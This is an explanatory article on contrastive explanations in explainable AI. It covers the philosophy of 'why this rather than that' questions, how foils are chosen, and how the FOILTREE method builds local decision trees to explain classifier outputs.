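# Contrastive explanations in explainable AI: answering "why this and not that?" with FOILTREE

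## What a contrastive explanation is

A contrastive explanation answers a question of the form "Why this rather than that?" In the standard example, a journalist reportedly asked the American bank robber Willie Sutton why he robbed banks, and Sutton answered that banks were where the money was. His answer explains why he robbed banks rather than other places, but not why he robbed banks rather than not robbing anything, which is presumably what the journalist wanted to know. The journalist's question can be read either way because it leaves the alternative unstated. *Why Someone Asked 'Why'* (Besch and Gerstenberg, 2026), a study of such questions, opens with this story.

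In a question of the form "why this and not that?", the fact is what happened, and the foil is the alternative the questioner has in mind, which did not happen. Both terms come from the philosopher Peter Lipton. In explainable AI, which tries to make the outputs of AI systems understandable to people, researchers use "fact" for the output a model gave and "foil" for another output it did not give. For example, a loan applicant might ask why the bank's software refused the loan rather than approving it, or a botanist might ask why an identification program labelled a flower Setosa and not Versicolor. *Contrastive Explanations with Local Foil Trees* (van der Waa, Robeer and colleagues, 2018) introduced FOILTREE, a method for answering such questions.

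One fact can have many foils, and the right answer depends on the foil. In *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, the computer scientist Tim Miller (2017) uses the example "Why did Elizabeth open the door?" The questioner may be wondering why she did not leave it closed, why she did not open the window, or why Michael did not open the door for her. "Because she was hot" works if the foil is leaving the door closed. If the foil is turning on the air conditioning, the same answer is still true and gives a real cause, but it explains nothing to the questioner, because being hot would have been an equally good reason to turn on the air conditioning.

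### The philosophical accounts

Miller (2018), in *Contrastive Explanation*, traces the idea to Alan Garfinkel, who used the Sutton story to argue for it, and to Bas van Fraassen, who made a similar case at about the same time, around 1980. On van Fraassen's account, a why-question has a topic, P; a contrast class, X, which is the set of alternatives against which the questioner sets P; and a relevance relation, R, which determines what sort of thing counts as a reason, such as a motive or an earlier physical event. An answer has the form "P, in contrast to the rest of X, because A". The questioner assumes that P is true, that everything else in X is false, and that some relevant A is true. Van Fraassen's example is the question of why Adam ate the apple. "Because he was hungry" explains why he ate it rather than handing it back to Eve, but not why he ate it rather than another fruit in the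 garden, since a pear would also have cured his hunger.

A good answer must also favour the fact P over its foils. This depends on how probable P is relative to them, so an answer can favour P while making it less likely, as van Fraassen noticed. Suppose P is one of a thousand alternatives. At first, P and nine others have a probability of 0.099 each, and the other 990 share the remaining 0.01. Learning A lowers P to 0.090 and spreads the other 0.91 evenly over the 999 foils, which gives each of them roughly 0.001. P is now slightly less probable than before, but about a hundred times more probable than any foil.

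Philip Kitcher and Wesley Salmon objected that this account is too permissive. If context alone fixes R, almost anything can pass as an explanation of anything. If van Fraassen adds constraints to prevent that, he has to accept that theories have an objective virtue beyond fitting the observations, which he did not want to do. The objection is serious for a general theory of scientific explanation, but it has less force when the account is applied to software that sorts cases into classes. There, the contrast class is the list of outputs the program can give, and the candidates for A are its inputs and what it does with them.

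Van Fraassen said little about what makes one cause favour the fact and another not. In *Making a Difference*, Lipton offered a test modelled on the controlled experiment, called the difference condition. To explain why P rather than Q, one cites a cause of P and, in a wording that Miller quotes, "the absence of a corresponding event in the history of not-Q". In Lipton's example, Smith contracted paresis, a brain disease that can follow from untreated syphilis, and Jones did not. The explanation is that Smith had untreated syphilis and Jones did not. If Jones had also had it, the syphilis would still be a cause of Smith's paresis, but it would not explain why Smith fell ill and Jones stayed well, and the condition correctly rules it out.

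David Lewis's rival rule gives the wrong answer in such cases. Under this rule, we explain a fact by citing a cause of it that would not have been a cause of the foil, had the foil occurred. Lewis went to Monash University in 1979 rather than to Oxford, and his explanation was that Monash had invited him. Lipton asks what follows if Oxford had invited him too. The Monash invitation would still have been a cause of his going to Monash and would not have been a cause of his going to Oxford, so under Lewis's rule it would explain the choice, which it plainly does not. The difference condition correctly rules out this explanation, because Oxford's invitation is a counterpart to Monash's.

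The condition is hard to apply when there is only one case. A rise in temperature is a perfectly good explanation of why the mercury in a thermometer rose rather than fell, yet there is no second thermometer whose history lacks that rise. The foil is only something the same thermometer might have done at that moment. Lipton concedes this and suggests that Jones was always a stand-in for Smith as Smith would have been without the disease. On his view, the underlying question is how Smith's past would have differed had he stayed well, holding fixed whatever that past has in common with Jones's. This approach might extend to the thermometer, though Lipton does not develop the extension.

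This matters for AI because a question about a single output is much more like the thermometer than the two patients. Someone who asks why a program labelled a photograph "spider" rather than "beetle" has only one photograph, so an explanation method has to supply the beetle for comparison. It might use a description of what the program generally labels "beetle", or an altered version of the photograph. Much of the difference between explanation methods comes from this choice.

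Gijsbers (2011), in *Explanation and determination*, goes further and argues that the two examples are of different kinds. "Rather than" can introduce alternatives to one outcome, only one of which can happen. It can also compare two cases that turned out differently, which raises two separate questions (why did Smith get paresis, and why did Jones not?) whose answers happen to rely on the same generalisation about syphilis. Miller similarly distinguishes asking why a program gave P rather than Q for this input from asking why it gave P for this input but Q for yesterday's. FOILTREE is built for questions about a single input.

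Some philosophers deny that the contrast adds anything. Dennis Temple held that "Why P rather than Q?" just means "Why P and not Q?", so a full answer explains both P and the absence of Q. Lipton gave a counterexample, which Gijsbers discusses at length: his preference for contemporary plays explains why he saw *Jumpers* rather than *Candide*, but not why he went to the theatre at all. Gijsbers explains that whoever asks "Why *Jumpers* rather than *Candide*?" lets the other person assume that it was one or the other. Someone who dislikes contemporary plays but dislikes old ones even more could therefore give the same answer, and it would still be a good one.

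That permission makes a contrastive answer shorter, and it seems to refute the view that the contrast adds nothing. The answer still has to mention the foil, though. Lipton points out that to explain why Kate rather than Frank won an essay prize, we need to say that her essay was better than Frank's, not just that it was good.

### What AI researchers took from it

A complete answer to "why did this happen?" would include a huge number of causes. David Lewis begins a list of the causes of one car crash with the icy road, the bald tyre, the drunk driver, the blind corner and the approaching car, and then adds "and more". People don't give such a list when they explain a crash to each other. In his 2017 review of more than 250 publications on explanation from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science, Miller complained that most work in explainable AI relied on researchers' own intuitions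 about what a good explanation is. He described several findings that he thought the field had missed. People want to know why P happened instead of Q. They pick one or two causes from many, find a cause more satisfying than a statistic, and fit their explanation to what they think the listener already believes.

Miller hoped the contrastive finding would make explaining easier in practice. An explainer who knows the foil needs only the differences between the two outcomes, and can give a complete answer without knowing every cause of the fact. The foil also shows which part of the system the questioner does not understand. His later paper gives the example of a program that labels a picture "crow". To explain the label, the program might list the beak, feathers, wings, feet and colour. But a person who asks "Why a crow instead of a magpie?" already knows that the picture shows a bird, and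 needs to hear only about the magpie's white colouring.

Lipton had made the same point about repairs. If a car is belching black smoke, a full list of the smoke's causes is not much help, because many of them also cause the car to run, and removing one might stop the engine. Explaining why the car is smoking rather than running normally helps the owner see where to look.

Miller reports that two philosophers, Van Bouwel and Weber, reject the claim that every why-question has a hidden foil. They argue that people who are merely curious may want the whole story, and that surprise prompts people to ask for a contrast. Even when people have a foil in mind, they tend not to state it, so a system has to ask for it or guess it. Miller's case also rests on how people explain things to one another. This is a reason to expect that software users will do better with contrastive explanations, but it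 is not yet evidence that they do.

### Classifiers, features and trees

A classifier is a program that takes a description of a case and returns one of a fixed list of classes. Each item in the description is a feature. Miller uses an imaginary classifier of arthropods with five features and four classes:

| Class | Legs | Stinger | Eyes | Compound eyes | Wings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spider | 8 | no | 8 | no | 0 |
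| Beetle | 6 | no | 2 | yes | 2 |
| Bee | 6 | yes | 5 | yes | 4 |
| Fly | 6 | no | 5 | yes | 2 |

The table is a toy example, not accurate zoology. In the version in Miller's 2018 paper, the program returns "Unknown" for any combination that matches no row.

Anyone can read this program's rule off the table. Real classifiers are often too complicated for that, or their owners keep the workings secret, so an outsider can only feed in inputs and read the outputs. A model treated this way is called a black-box model.

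A decision tree is a classifier that a person can follow. Each internal node tests one feature, each branch stands for one result of the test, and each path ends in a leaf with a class label. A tree for classifying arthropods might first test for more than seven legs. Animals that pass are labelled Spider. The rest are tested for a stinger, and those that have one are labelled Bee. A last node tests for more than three eyes and separates the flies from the beetles.

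A surrogate is a simpler model, often a decision tree, trained to imitate a black-box model in order to explain it. Van der Waa and colleagues train a small tree on the black-box model's outputs for cases near the one in question, then compare two of its leaves.

Explanations of this sort explain a program's output, and may reveal little about why the world is as it is. Miller remarks that a spider is a spider because of its genes, not its eight legs. The legs are a cause of the program's label, so "because it has eight legs" explains the label. Similarly, an explanation of why a bank's software refused a loan identifies what the software responded to, which need not be what makes people default.

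### Three answers that are easy to confuse

Suppose the program receives an animal with six legs, a stinger, five eyes, compound eyes and four wings, and returns "Bee".

Someone may ask "Why Bee?" Two widely used methods, LIME and SHAP, answer such questions by scoring how much each feature contributes to the output. Miller shows that all five features in the toy classifier are causes of the output under a standard formal definition, since changing any one of them stops the program from returning "Bee". A complete list of causes therefore has five entries, and with dozens of features it would have dozens. Van der Waa and colleagues criticize existing methods for either showing the whole ordered list or cutting it off at an arbitrary point.

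The contrastive explanation for "Why Bee rather than Fly?" is that the animal has a stinger and four wings, whereas a fly has no stinger and two wings. It is shorter than a full explanation because it leaves out the number of legs, the number of eyes and the presence of compound eyes, which are the same for both. The answer depends on the foil. If the foil is Beetle, the number of eyes also differs, which makes three features. If the foil is Spider, all five features differ, and the explanation is no shorter. A contrast therefore shortens an explanation only to the extent that fact and foil resemble each other, and with a distant foil somebody still has to choose which features to mention. Miller's own sample dialogue includes such a choice without comment. When asked why an image is a spider instead of a beetle, the system mentions only the legs, although spiders and beetles differ in four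 features in the table.

Van der Waa and colleagues explain why the contrast between Bee and Fly can't be found by comparing how features rank in a list of contributions for each class. A feature can hold the same rank in both lists but play a quite different part in each. The number of wings could rank first in both, because four wings point to a bee and two to a fly. The difference in rank would then be zero, even though the number of wings is one of the two features that separate the classes.

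A counterfactual explanation is a changed version of the case for which the model would give a different output. If the bee in the toy example had three wings and was otherwise unchanged, the classifier would label it "Unknown". "With three wings it would not have been labelled a bee" is therefore a correct counterfactual explanation, even though it does not involve flies. A counterfactual can also target a chosen class. Changing the label to "Fly" requires removing the stinger and reducing the wings to two.

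Contrastive and counterfactual explanations are not interchangeable, though people confuse them because they can name the same features, as they do here. Miller observes that "it has four wings instead of two" is a satisfactory answer to "Why Bee rather than Fly?", even from someone who knows nothing else about the animal. But changing only the number of wings would not change the program's answer to Fly, because an animal with two wings and a stinger matches no row of the table and the program returns "Unknown". A contrastive explanation can satisfy the person asking by stating only part of the difference between fact and foil, whereas a counterfactual explanation describes a whole altered input, and its correctness depends on the model's output for that input.

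Papers disagree on whether counterfactual explanations are contrastive. *A multi-component framework for the analysis and design of explainable artificial intelligence* (2020) uses the term "contrastive explanation" for answers to "How could I alter the data to get outcome X?", which is a request for a counterfactual. *Semantics and explanation* (2020) counts counterfactual explanations as contrastive because they point to changes in the input that would have led to another outcome. This view has some merit, since the other outcome serves as a kind of foil. In *Generating Context-Aware Contrastive Explanations in Rule-based Systems*, Herbold, Sadeghi and Vogelsang (2024) distinguish the two, using "contrastive" for explanations of why the fact occurred and the foil did not, and "counterfactual" for explanations of what would have brought the foil about. Miller complains that most AI methods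 for answering "why not?" questions produce counterfactuals and make no explicit use of the difference between fact and foil. He grants that the distinction may be trivial algorithmically, but thinks it crucial for helping people understand a decision.

Much of the confusion probably comes from examples with only two classes, where the distinction nearly vanishes. Suppose a classifier returns "Bee" for more than three wings and "Fly" for anything else. There is only one possible foil, so any change that moves the output away from "Bee" moves it to "Fly", and a counterfactual that targets a chosen foil is the same as one that only has to change the output. "It has more than three wings, and a fly has at most three" and "with three wings it would have been labelled a fly" convey almost the same information. Even a list of contributions comes closer to a contrastive explanation, because whatever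 counts towards "Bee" counts equally against "Fly". The remaining difference is that the contrastive explanation gives a condition covering a whole range of cases, while the counterfactual gives one particular case on the other side of the line. A loan decision with the outputs "approve" and "refuse" also has only one possible foil, so a method that cannot target a chosen foil is at no disadvantage on such data.

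## Choosing the foil

FOILTREE needs a foil first because it trains a small tree to separate the foil class from every other class, so the tree depends on which foil is chosen. In van der Waa and colleagues' procedure, the foil either comes from the user's question or is derived by the software. *Contrastive and counterfactual explanations for machine learning (ML)* (Robeer, 2018), which documents the method's Python package, lists the second most likely class as the default. The alternatives are a random class, "greater" or "smaller" for a numerical prediction, and a foil that the user sets by hand.

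### Asking the user

Only the user knows what they expected, so a foil they state is the most reliable kind. In user studies of explanations drawn from decision trees, Maruf et al. found that people valued contrastive explanations especially when they had expected a different output.

Miller warns that getting people to state the foil may be difficult or even infeasible, and suggests that a system might infer it from the user's gaze or gestures, or from whatever was abnormal about the event. People also seem to dislike the extra step of being asked. In *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024), Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues had some participants make their own choice first and used that choice as the foil. These participants felt less competent and less free to choose than those who saw a contrastive explanation before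 choosing.

A user may also state a foil that the method can't handle. Someone might ask why a program that sorts flowers into three species of iris did not label one "tulip". *A Human-Centric Approach to Explainable AI for Personalized Education* (2025) also lists contrasts between objects (why is a car red, while a bus is yellow?) and between times (why was the water liquid yesterday but solid today?), where the foil is not another output for the same case. None of the options in Robeer's package covers these.

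### The second most likely class

Many classifiers return a probability for each class as well as a label. By default, FOILTREE uses the second most probable class as the foil, so the user doesn't have to specify one. Robeer justifies this choice by noting that the user may have expected that class instead. That class will also often resemble the fact, which keeps the explanation short.

Van der Waa and colleagues used this default in all their tests, but they admit that it may not be the contrast the user wants. For future work, they suggest a feedback loop through which the software would learn which foil people ask for in which situations.

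An invented example shows what can go wrong. Suppose a bank's software has three possible outputs: approve a loan, refer the application to a loan officer, or refuse it. An applicant has debts of 9 and an income of 25, both in thousands of dollars. For applicants like her, the software behaves roughly like this:

| Output | Probability for this applicant | What it takes to get this output |
|---|---|---|
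| Refuse | 0.55 | neither of the conditions below |
| Refer | 0.35 | debt at most 8 |
| Approve | 0.10 | debt at most 5 and income at least 30 |

The applicant asks why the bank refused her. The runner-up is "refer", so the default explanation is that the bank refused her rather than referring her because her debt is above 8. She almost certainly wanted to know why the bank had not approved the loan, and the reason is that her debt is above 5 and her income is below 30. If she acts on the default explanation and pays her debt down to 8, she will get a referral without having been told that her income also matters for approval.

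The answer she got is true, and it would suit a bank employee who wanted to know how close the case came to a human review. But it doesn't answer her question, and she couldn't tell that from the wording "refused because debt is above 8". An explanation that names its foil at least lets the reader notice the mismatch. Robeer's package does this, producing sentences of the form "The model predicted 'setosa' instead of 'versicolor' because...".

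The default choice of the runner-up as the foil also means little when the model is very confident. With probabilities of 0.98, 0.011 and 0.009, a difference of only 0.002 determines which class becomes the foil. Some black-box models return only a label, so the software can't identify a runner-up at all.

### Random classes and numerical predictions

Choosing a foil at random requires no probabilities and no knowledge of the user, but it has few other advantages. In the loan example, it would pick "approve" half the time. With more classes, it will more often pick one that has little in common with the fact. How much this matters depends on the task. Buçinca and colleagues tried random foils in a task where people chose one of seven exercises for a fictional person, and they say that almost any of the exercises would have met some of that person's needs. They expect random foils to do worse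 in medicine, where a random treatment would often be useless or harmful, and considering it would waste a clinician's time.

A numerical prediction has no list of classes from which to choose a foil. Robeer's example is a student who asks why the software predicts a grade of 6.5 rather than a higher one. The foil is every grade above 6.5, which turns the problem into one with two outputs. Somebody still has to choose the direction, though a student who asks about a grade probably wants a higher one. The greater difficulty is that "higher" covers both 6.6 and 9, so a student who needs an 8 to keep a scholarship may learn only what separates a 6.5 from a slightly higher grade.

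### Predicting what the user expected

Buçinca and colleagues object that foils like FOILTREE's are "model-centric", because a model's ranking of the alternatives may not match how people think about the task. To choose the foil, they train a second model on people's choices to predict what a person would have picked. In one of their examples, a fictional 62-year-old retiree named Natalie wants to build muscle and become more flexible. The AI suggests pilates, while the second model predicts that a person would choose resistance training. The explanation is that pilates does more for flexibility, although resistance training may build more muscle. It omits the points on which the two exercises are equally suitable.

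To provide training data for the second model, 20 people each chose an exercise for five characters, without help from an AI. Each choice ranks one exercise above six others, so the 100 choices gave 600 pairwise comparisons. The trained model correctly predicted which exercise people would prefer in 69% of pairs, compared with 50% for random guessing.

Buçinca and colleagues checked how often the foil predicted by their model of human choices matched the task model's second-best option, the usual default. Over ten sets of 100 characters, the two agreed 62.7% of the time. A random pick from the six remaining exercises would agree about 17% of the time, so the default is much better than chance but still misses the predicted human choice more than a third of the time. This comparison is between the outputs of two models, and the model of human choices is only moderately accurate, so it doesn't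 measure how often either foil is the one a particular user has in mind. The 20 people often disagreed with one another, so a foil based on the average person will be wrong for many individuals. Buçinca and colleagues suggest training a separate model for each user or, in medicine, taking the foil from the treatment guidelines.

Showing people a foil can also influence what they choose. When participants did not follow the AI's suggestion, they were more likely to pick the foil if the explanation had mentioned it. This happened about as often with random foils as with predicted ones.

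Herbold and colleagues predict the foil from a user's history instead. They work on home and office automation, where software follows rules such as "if the meeting room is occupied, turn the status light orange". When someone asks about a result, their program scores every rule that would have produced a different one. The score combines how many conditions the rule shares with the one that fired, whether the person asking wrote it, how often it fires, and how often the system has already explained it.

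In one test case, Alice sees people leaving a meeting and asks why the light outside the room is still orange. Green for an empty room scores highest among the candidate foils (0.83), ahead of no light after closing time (0.45) and blue for rain at lunchtime (0.36), so the program explains why the light is not green. When Bob asks the same question, it explains why the light is not blue. Bob wrote the rule about rain, which only partly explains the difference. If we change only who wrote which rule and keep the other figures from Alice's case, green still scores highest for Bob, by 0.55 to 0.50, so his result must also depend on different counts of past events. The counts in Alice's case are made up. Herbold and colleagues wrote all four test cases themselves, so we know that the program runs, but not how often it would correctly guess a real user's foil.

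### How people infer an unstated foil

Besch and Gerstenberg tested how people guess each other's foils. They recruited 200 people in the United States to read 15 short vignettes, three versions each of five scenarios. About a quarter of the participants also read a why-question, such as "Why did Sally open the window?", and chose which of three contrasts the questioner meant. The other participants did not see the why-question. One group chose which of three events could happen next, another chose which alternative was closest to what had happened, and the last chose which could have happened instead.

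The third of these judgements predicted the foil best. Across the 45 options, the share of people who chose an option as the foil correlated at 0.82 with the share who said it could have happened instead. The correlation was 0.62 for closeness and 0.58 for what people expected beforehand. The measures overlap a good deal, since expectations before and after the event correlated at 0.86. But when Besch and Gerstenberg used them to predict individual choices, prior expectations did worse than treating the three options as equally likely.

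One version of the window scenario suggests why the outcome matters so much to the choice of foil. Frank would like cooler air, and opening the window would not help much, but turning on the air conditioning would. Before anything happens, a reader might expect Frank to act or somebody to turn on the air conditioning. Once the reader learns that Sally opened the window, the obvious alternative is that she could have turned on the air conditioning.

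If the same holds for classifiers, a model of what users would have chosen before seeing the output, like the one Buçinca and colleagues built, may miss the foil they have in mind afterwards. But it may well not hold, because the vignettes described people's actions, participants picked from three prepared options, and Besch and Gerstenberg told them to assume that the questioner knew as much as they did. Someone who asks about a bank's software usually knows much less than its designers.

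Besch and Gerstenberg also gave the task to four language models, collecting 50 answers to each question. This is relevant to any system in which a language model has to turn a user's bare "why?" into a foil. They counted how often each model's most frequent choice of foil was the same as people's:

| Model | Vignettes matched, out of 15 |
|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B | 12 |
| GPT-5.2 | 10 |
| Mistral-7B | 6 |
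| Qwen2.5-7B | 5 |

Guessing among three options would produce five matches on average, so the two small models did little or no better than chance. The larger two often agreed with people, but their own judgements about what could have happened instead accounted for less of the variation in their choices of foil (37% for GPT-5.2 and 31% for Llama, compared with 67% for people). None of the three judgements predicted any model's individual choices better than treating the options as equally likely.

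None of the four models is current, and each had to answer with a single letter without reasoning first, so newer models may well do better. Besch and Gerstenberg conclude that, for now, people who ask a chatbot "why?" may need to state the foil.

### Valid foils, and answering for all of them

A system can also avoid guessing the foil by answering for every possible one, but it then needs a rule for which alternatives count. *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (Winikoff, 2026) gives such a rule for belief-desire-intention agents, programs that choose actions using explicit beliefs and goals.

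Winikoff's example is an agent that wants coffee. It can get poor but free coffee from the kitchen, which requires a staff card, either its own or a colleague's. It can get better coffee from Ann's office if she is in, or good but expensive coffee from a shop. The agent fetches its own card and gets coffee from the kitchen.

A valid foil is an action that the agent could have taken instead of the fact. Checking this directly would mean searching through everything the agent might have done, so Winikoff uses a simpler test on the agent's tree of goals and plans. The fact and the foil must both lie below a point in the tree where the agent picks one of several options, and each must be a possible first action of the option it belongs to.

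When the agent fetches its own card, this test allows three valid foils: fetching a colleague's card, going to Ann's office and going to the shop. Taking a coffee pod in Ann's office is not a valid foil, because the agent would have to go there first. "Why did you go to the kitchen?" has no valid foil, because the agent had already committed to kitchen coffee one step earlier, when it fetched the card. If a person asks that question with the shop in mind, the question is sensible but applies to fetching the card, when the agent could still have gone to the shop.

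The full answer to "Why did you fetch your own card?" has six parts. The agent wanted kitchen coffee, it had its own card, a staff card was available, Ann was not in her office, it preferred its own card to a colleague's, and it preferred kitchen coffee to shop coffee. If the questioner states the foil "rather than a colleague's card", the answer is only that the agent had its own card and preferred to use it.

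When the questioner states no foil, Winikoff takes the union of the explanations for all valid foils. The union leaves out a part of the full explanation only if the explanation for every valid foil leaves it out. As long as the questioner's foil is valid, the union contains the answer to their question, but it can be as long as the full explanation. This happens in the coffee example, where under Winikoff's rules the explanation for the foil "going to the shop" contains all six parts. It also happens with the toy classifier of arthropods, where the answer to "Why Bee rather than Spider?" lists all five features.

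The union can be shorter than the full explanation. Winikoff assumes that people ask about the first action that surprised them, and so leaves out the preconditions of earlier actions whatever the foil is. How much shorter this makes the union in practice is unknown. On 1,000 randomly generated trees, Winikoff found that once full explanations had more than ten parts, the median contrastive explanation hardly grew with them. But each of those contrastive explanations had a single stated foil, and Winikoff did not measure the unions.

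Guessing a single foil keeps the answer short but risks leaving out what the person wanted to know. In one of Winikoff's scenarios, a robot flips a pancake with a spatula and explains, "I did this because I have a spatula." The foil here was tossing the pancake. Participants tended to prefer the full explanation, which also mentioned that the first side was ready. Winikoff thinks they may not have considered tossing a likely alternative, and recommends making sure that the foil matches what the user expected, for example by having the user state it.

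## Building the foil tree

Once FOILTREE has a foil, it can build the tree that gives its answer. Jasper van der Waa, Marcel Robeer and three co-authors from the Dutch research organisation TNO and the universities of Delft and Utrecht presented the method at a machine-learning workshop in Stockholm in 2018. Robeer had developed foil trees in a master's thesis at Utrecht, *Contrastive Explanation for Machine Learning* (2018), building on a review of 84 existing methods for parts that would suit contrastive explanations.

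Robeer's original Python package still exists but is no longer actively maintained, according to its newer description, reproduced in Ecosyste.ms' *contrastiveexplanation*. The description refers users to a re-implementation, which is part of Explabox, a toolkit that offers foil trees as one of six ways to explain a single output of a text model.

### The eight steps

van der Waa and colleagues divide the method into eight steps:

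1. Retrieve the fact.
2. Identify the foil, from the user's question or by a default such as the second most likely class.
3. Generate or sample a set of data points around the case in question.
4. Train a decision tree on these points, giving more weight to those that resemble the case.
5. Find the fact-leaf, where the case itself falls.
6. Find a foil-leaf, normally the one fewest nodes away from the fact-leaf.
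7. Work out which conditions separate the two leaves, and merge those that concern the same feature.
8. Put the difference into words.

Steps 3 and 4 produce the tree. The later steps only read it, so they can't repair a tree that misrepresents the model.

### Sampling

The simplest source of data points is an existing data set, such as a bank's past loan applications. These cases are realistic, but few may resemble the case being explained, and someone outside the bank may not have any. *OptiLIME* (Visani, Bagli and Chesani, 2020) discusses a variant of LIME that trains its surrogate only on real cases. This variant gives the same explanation on every run, but it may approximate the model badly in regions with few training points. *ITL-LIME* (2025) addresses this shortage by adding real cases from a related data set. It clusters that data set, finds the cluster most similar to the case being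 explained, and combines the cluster's members with the case's own neighbours.

The software can also generate points from a normal distribution (a bell curve). This can produce any number of points, as close to the case as needed, but someone has to choose the spread. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) shows how much this choice matters, using artificial data with eight features. A known decision tree divided the data into regions, and a separate linear rule assigned the labels in each region. When LIME sampled around a case with the same standard deviation as the training data, it identified the features that divided the regions. With a tenth of that standard deviation, it identified the three features that mattered within the case's own region. Both answers are correct, but they describe the model at different scales.

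Sampling too narrowly causes a further problem for FOILTREE. LIME can fit a line to any outputs, but a foil tree needs some points that the model classifies as the foil. If the sample contains none, the tree has no foil-leaf and the method can't produce an explanation. If it contains only three, the conditions leading to the foil-leaf will depend heavily on where those points lie.

Normal distributions can produce impossible values too. The loan applicant from the earlier example has debts of $9,000. If the software draws debts around that value with a standard deviation of $5,000, about 4% of them will be negative.

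Drawing each feature from its own distribution in the real data (its marginal distribution) avoids this. Every debt in the sample is then one that some applicant had, and this also works for features such as occupation, which have no bell curve. But because the software draws each feature separately, it loses the relationships between them. Suppose 5% of a bank's applicants are under 20 and 10% have held their job for at least 25 years. About one sampled point in 200 will belong to both groups, though no real applicant does.

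The black-box model gives an output for such a point even though it wasn't trained on any like it. The tree may then place a split to fit outputs that no real applicant would receive. This is tolerable for an engineer who wants to know how the program responds to all inputs, including strange ones, but much less so for an applicant who wants to know what to change. *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI* (2026) recommends checking separately whether a surrogate agrees with the model and whether the sampled points represent the intended inputs, since a surrogate can agree with the model on points that don't represent those inputs.

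Van der Waa and colleagues allow for more complex sampling methods, and one that preserves the connections between features would be an obvious improvement.

### Labelling

The software next runs the black-box model on every point and labels the point "foil" or "not foil" according to the output. If the applicant asks why the bank refused her loan rather than approving it, the software labels the points that the model approves "foil" and those it refuses or refers to a loan officer "not foil".

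The labels come from the model even when the points are real cases with known outcomes, so an applicant the model would approve is labeled approved even if they later defaulted.

Visani and colleagues point out that a surrogate's training data contain no noise, because each label is exactly what the model returns for that point. If the model always gives the same output for the same input, a tree with enough nodes could reproduce every label in the sample, but it could still be wrong about cases between the sampled points.

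Using only two labels discards the model's confidence. A point with a 49% probability of approval and one with a 1% probability can both be labeled "not foil", and the tree treats them alike.

### Weighting

The tree has to be accurate near the case in question, and errors elsewhere matter less. FOILTREE therefore borrows a method from LIME, which *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016) introduced. LIME samples points both near the case and far from it, and gives the near ones more weight.

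A function called a kernel converts distance into weight. The version in Visani and colleagues' paper is

weight = exp(−d²/k),

where d is the distance between the point and the case, and k is the kernel width. A point identical to the case has a weight of 1, and the weight falls towards 0 as the distance grows. A larger k makes it fall more slowly. Van der Waa and colleagues leave the kernel open and require only that more similar points receive higher weights.

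The distance depends on the units. With both debt and income in thousands of dollars, a difference of 4 in debt and 1 in income gives a distance of about 4.1. If income is in dollars instead, the distance becomes about 1,000, and debt hardly affects it. The usual remedy is to rescale the features first, for example by dividing each by its standard deviation. *LIME and Neighborhood*, a book chapter from SLDS-LMU on these choices, acknowledges that data mixing numbers and categories are harder to handle. There is no natural way to decide how much debt equals the difference between a nurse and a plumber.

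### Choosing the splits

A training program builds a decision tree from the top down. It tries many tests, such as "debt at most 5" or "income at least 30", and keeps the one that best separates the two labels. It then repeats the search within each of the two groups until it meets a stopping condition, such as a maximum depth.

To compare tests, the program needs a measure of how mixed a group is. A common one is Gini impurity. If p is the share of the foil in a group, the impurity is

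G = 1 − p² − (1 − p)² = 2p(1 − p).

This is 0 when all points have the same label and reaches its maximum of 0.5 when the labels are evenly divided. If the points are weighted, p is the foil's share of the total weight instead of the number of points.

Suppose two "not foil" points lie at a distance of 0.5 from the case and two "foil" points lie at a distance of 2. If the kernel is exp(−d²), which sets k to 1, each near point has a weight of exp(−0.25), or about 0.779, and each far point has a weight of exp(−4), or about 0.018.

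Without weights, the foil's share is 2 out of 4, or 0.5, and the impurity is 0.5, the highest possible with two classes. Weighting the points by nearness reduces the foil's share to 0.037/1.594, or about 0.02, and the impurity to about 0.045, which makes the group almost pure.

The value of a split is the amount by which it lowers impurity. The documentation of Empulse, a Python package for machine learning, gives the formula for a weighted tree. For the first split, it is

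decrease = G − (W_L/W) × G_L − (W_R/W) × G_R,

where W is the total weight, W_L and W_R are the weights that go left and right, and G_L and G_R are the impurities of the two new groups. Further down the tree, the program also multiplies the result by the share of the total weight that reaches the node. For the four points, three possible splits compare as follows:

| What the split separates | Decrease without weights | Decrease with weights |
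|---|---|---|
| Both foil points from both others | 0.500 | 0.045 |
| One foil point from the other three | 0.167 | 0.022 |
| One "not foil" point from the other three | 0.167 | 0.001 |

The perfect split scores best with or without weighting. If no single test could produce it, the other two splits would score equally in an unweighted tree. In the weighted tree, the split that isolates a foil point scores clearly better, because the foil points are now the rare ones and cause nearly all the remaining impurity.

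Weighting can also make the foil harder to find. The model did not predict the foil for the case in question, so foil points tend to be farther away, and the kernel gives them less weight. In this example, a leaf containing one "not foil" point at a distance of 0.5 would need 43 foil points at a distance of 2 to be labelled "foil". Similarly, if the program ignores splits that lower impurity by less than 0.05, an unweighted tree would separate the four points perfectly, but the weighted tree would not split and would have no foil-leaf. Empulse avoids this with a default threshold of zero. Visani and colleagues found a comparable problem in LIME, whose default penalty on large coefficients can shrink an explanation's coefficients towards zero when the kernel is narrow.

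For the refused applicant, with "approve" as the foil, a good tree would need only two tests. It would first check whether debt is at most 5 and, if so, whether income is at least 30. It would label cases that pass both tests "foil" and all others "not foil".

A linear surrogate like LIME's couldn't represent this corner-shaped region because its boundary is a single straight line. *bLIMEy* (2019) shows the same difference on a data set of two interlocking crescents, where a local tree follows the model's winding boundary much better than a line does. Trees are less suited to sloped boundaries, such as "debt below a fifth of income", which they have to approximate with a staircase of separate tests.

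### The foil against everything else

Machine-learning researchers call this kind of tree one-versus-all because it separates one class from all the others together. Training the tree only on the fact and the foil, the two classes the question mentions, could mislead. In the loan example, refused applicants all have debts above 8 and approved ones have debts of at most 5. Without the referrals, a single test such as "debt at most 6.5" separates the two groups perfectly, so the tree would not use income. But an applicant who reduced her debt to 6 would pass that test and still get a referral, not an approval.

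The one-versus-all tree must also separate the foil from the referrals, so it needs both the stricter limit on debt and the condition on income. Because refusals and referrals are both labelled "not foil", the tree does not learn to distinguish them, and a refused applicant and a referred applicant may well fall into the same leaf and receive the same explanation. Strictly speaking, the tree explains why the model did not give the foil, which is usually what the person asking wants to know.

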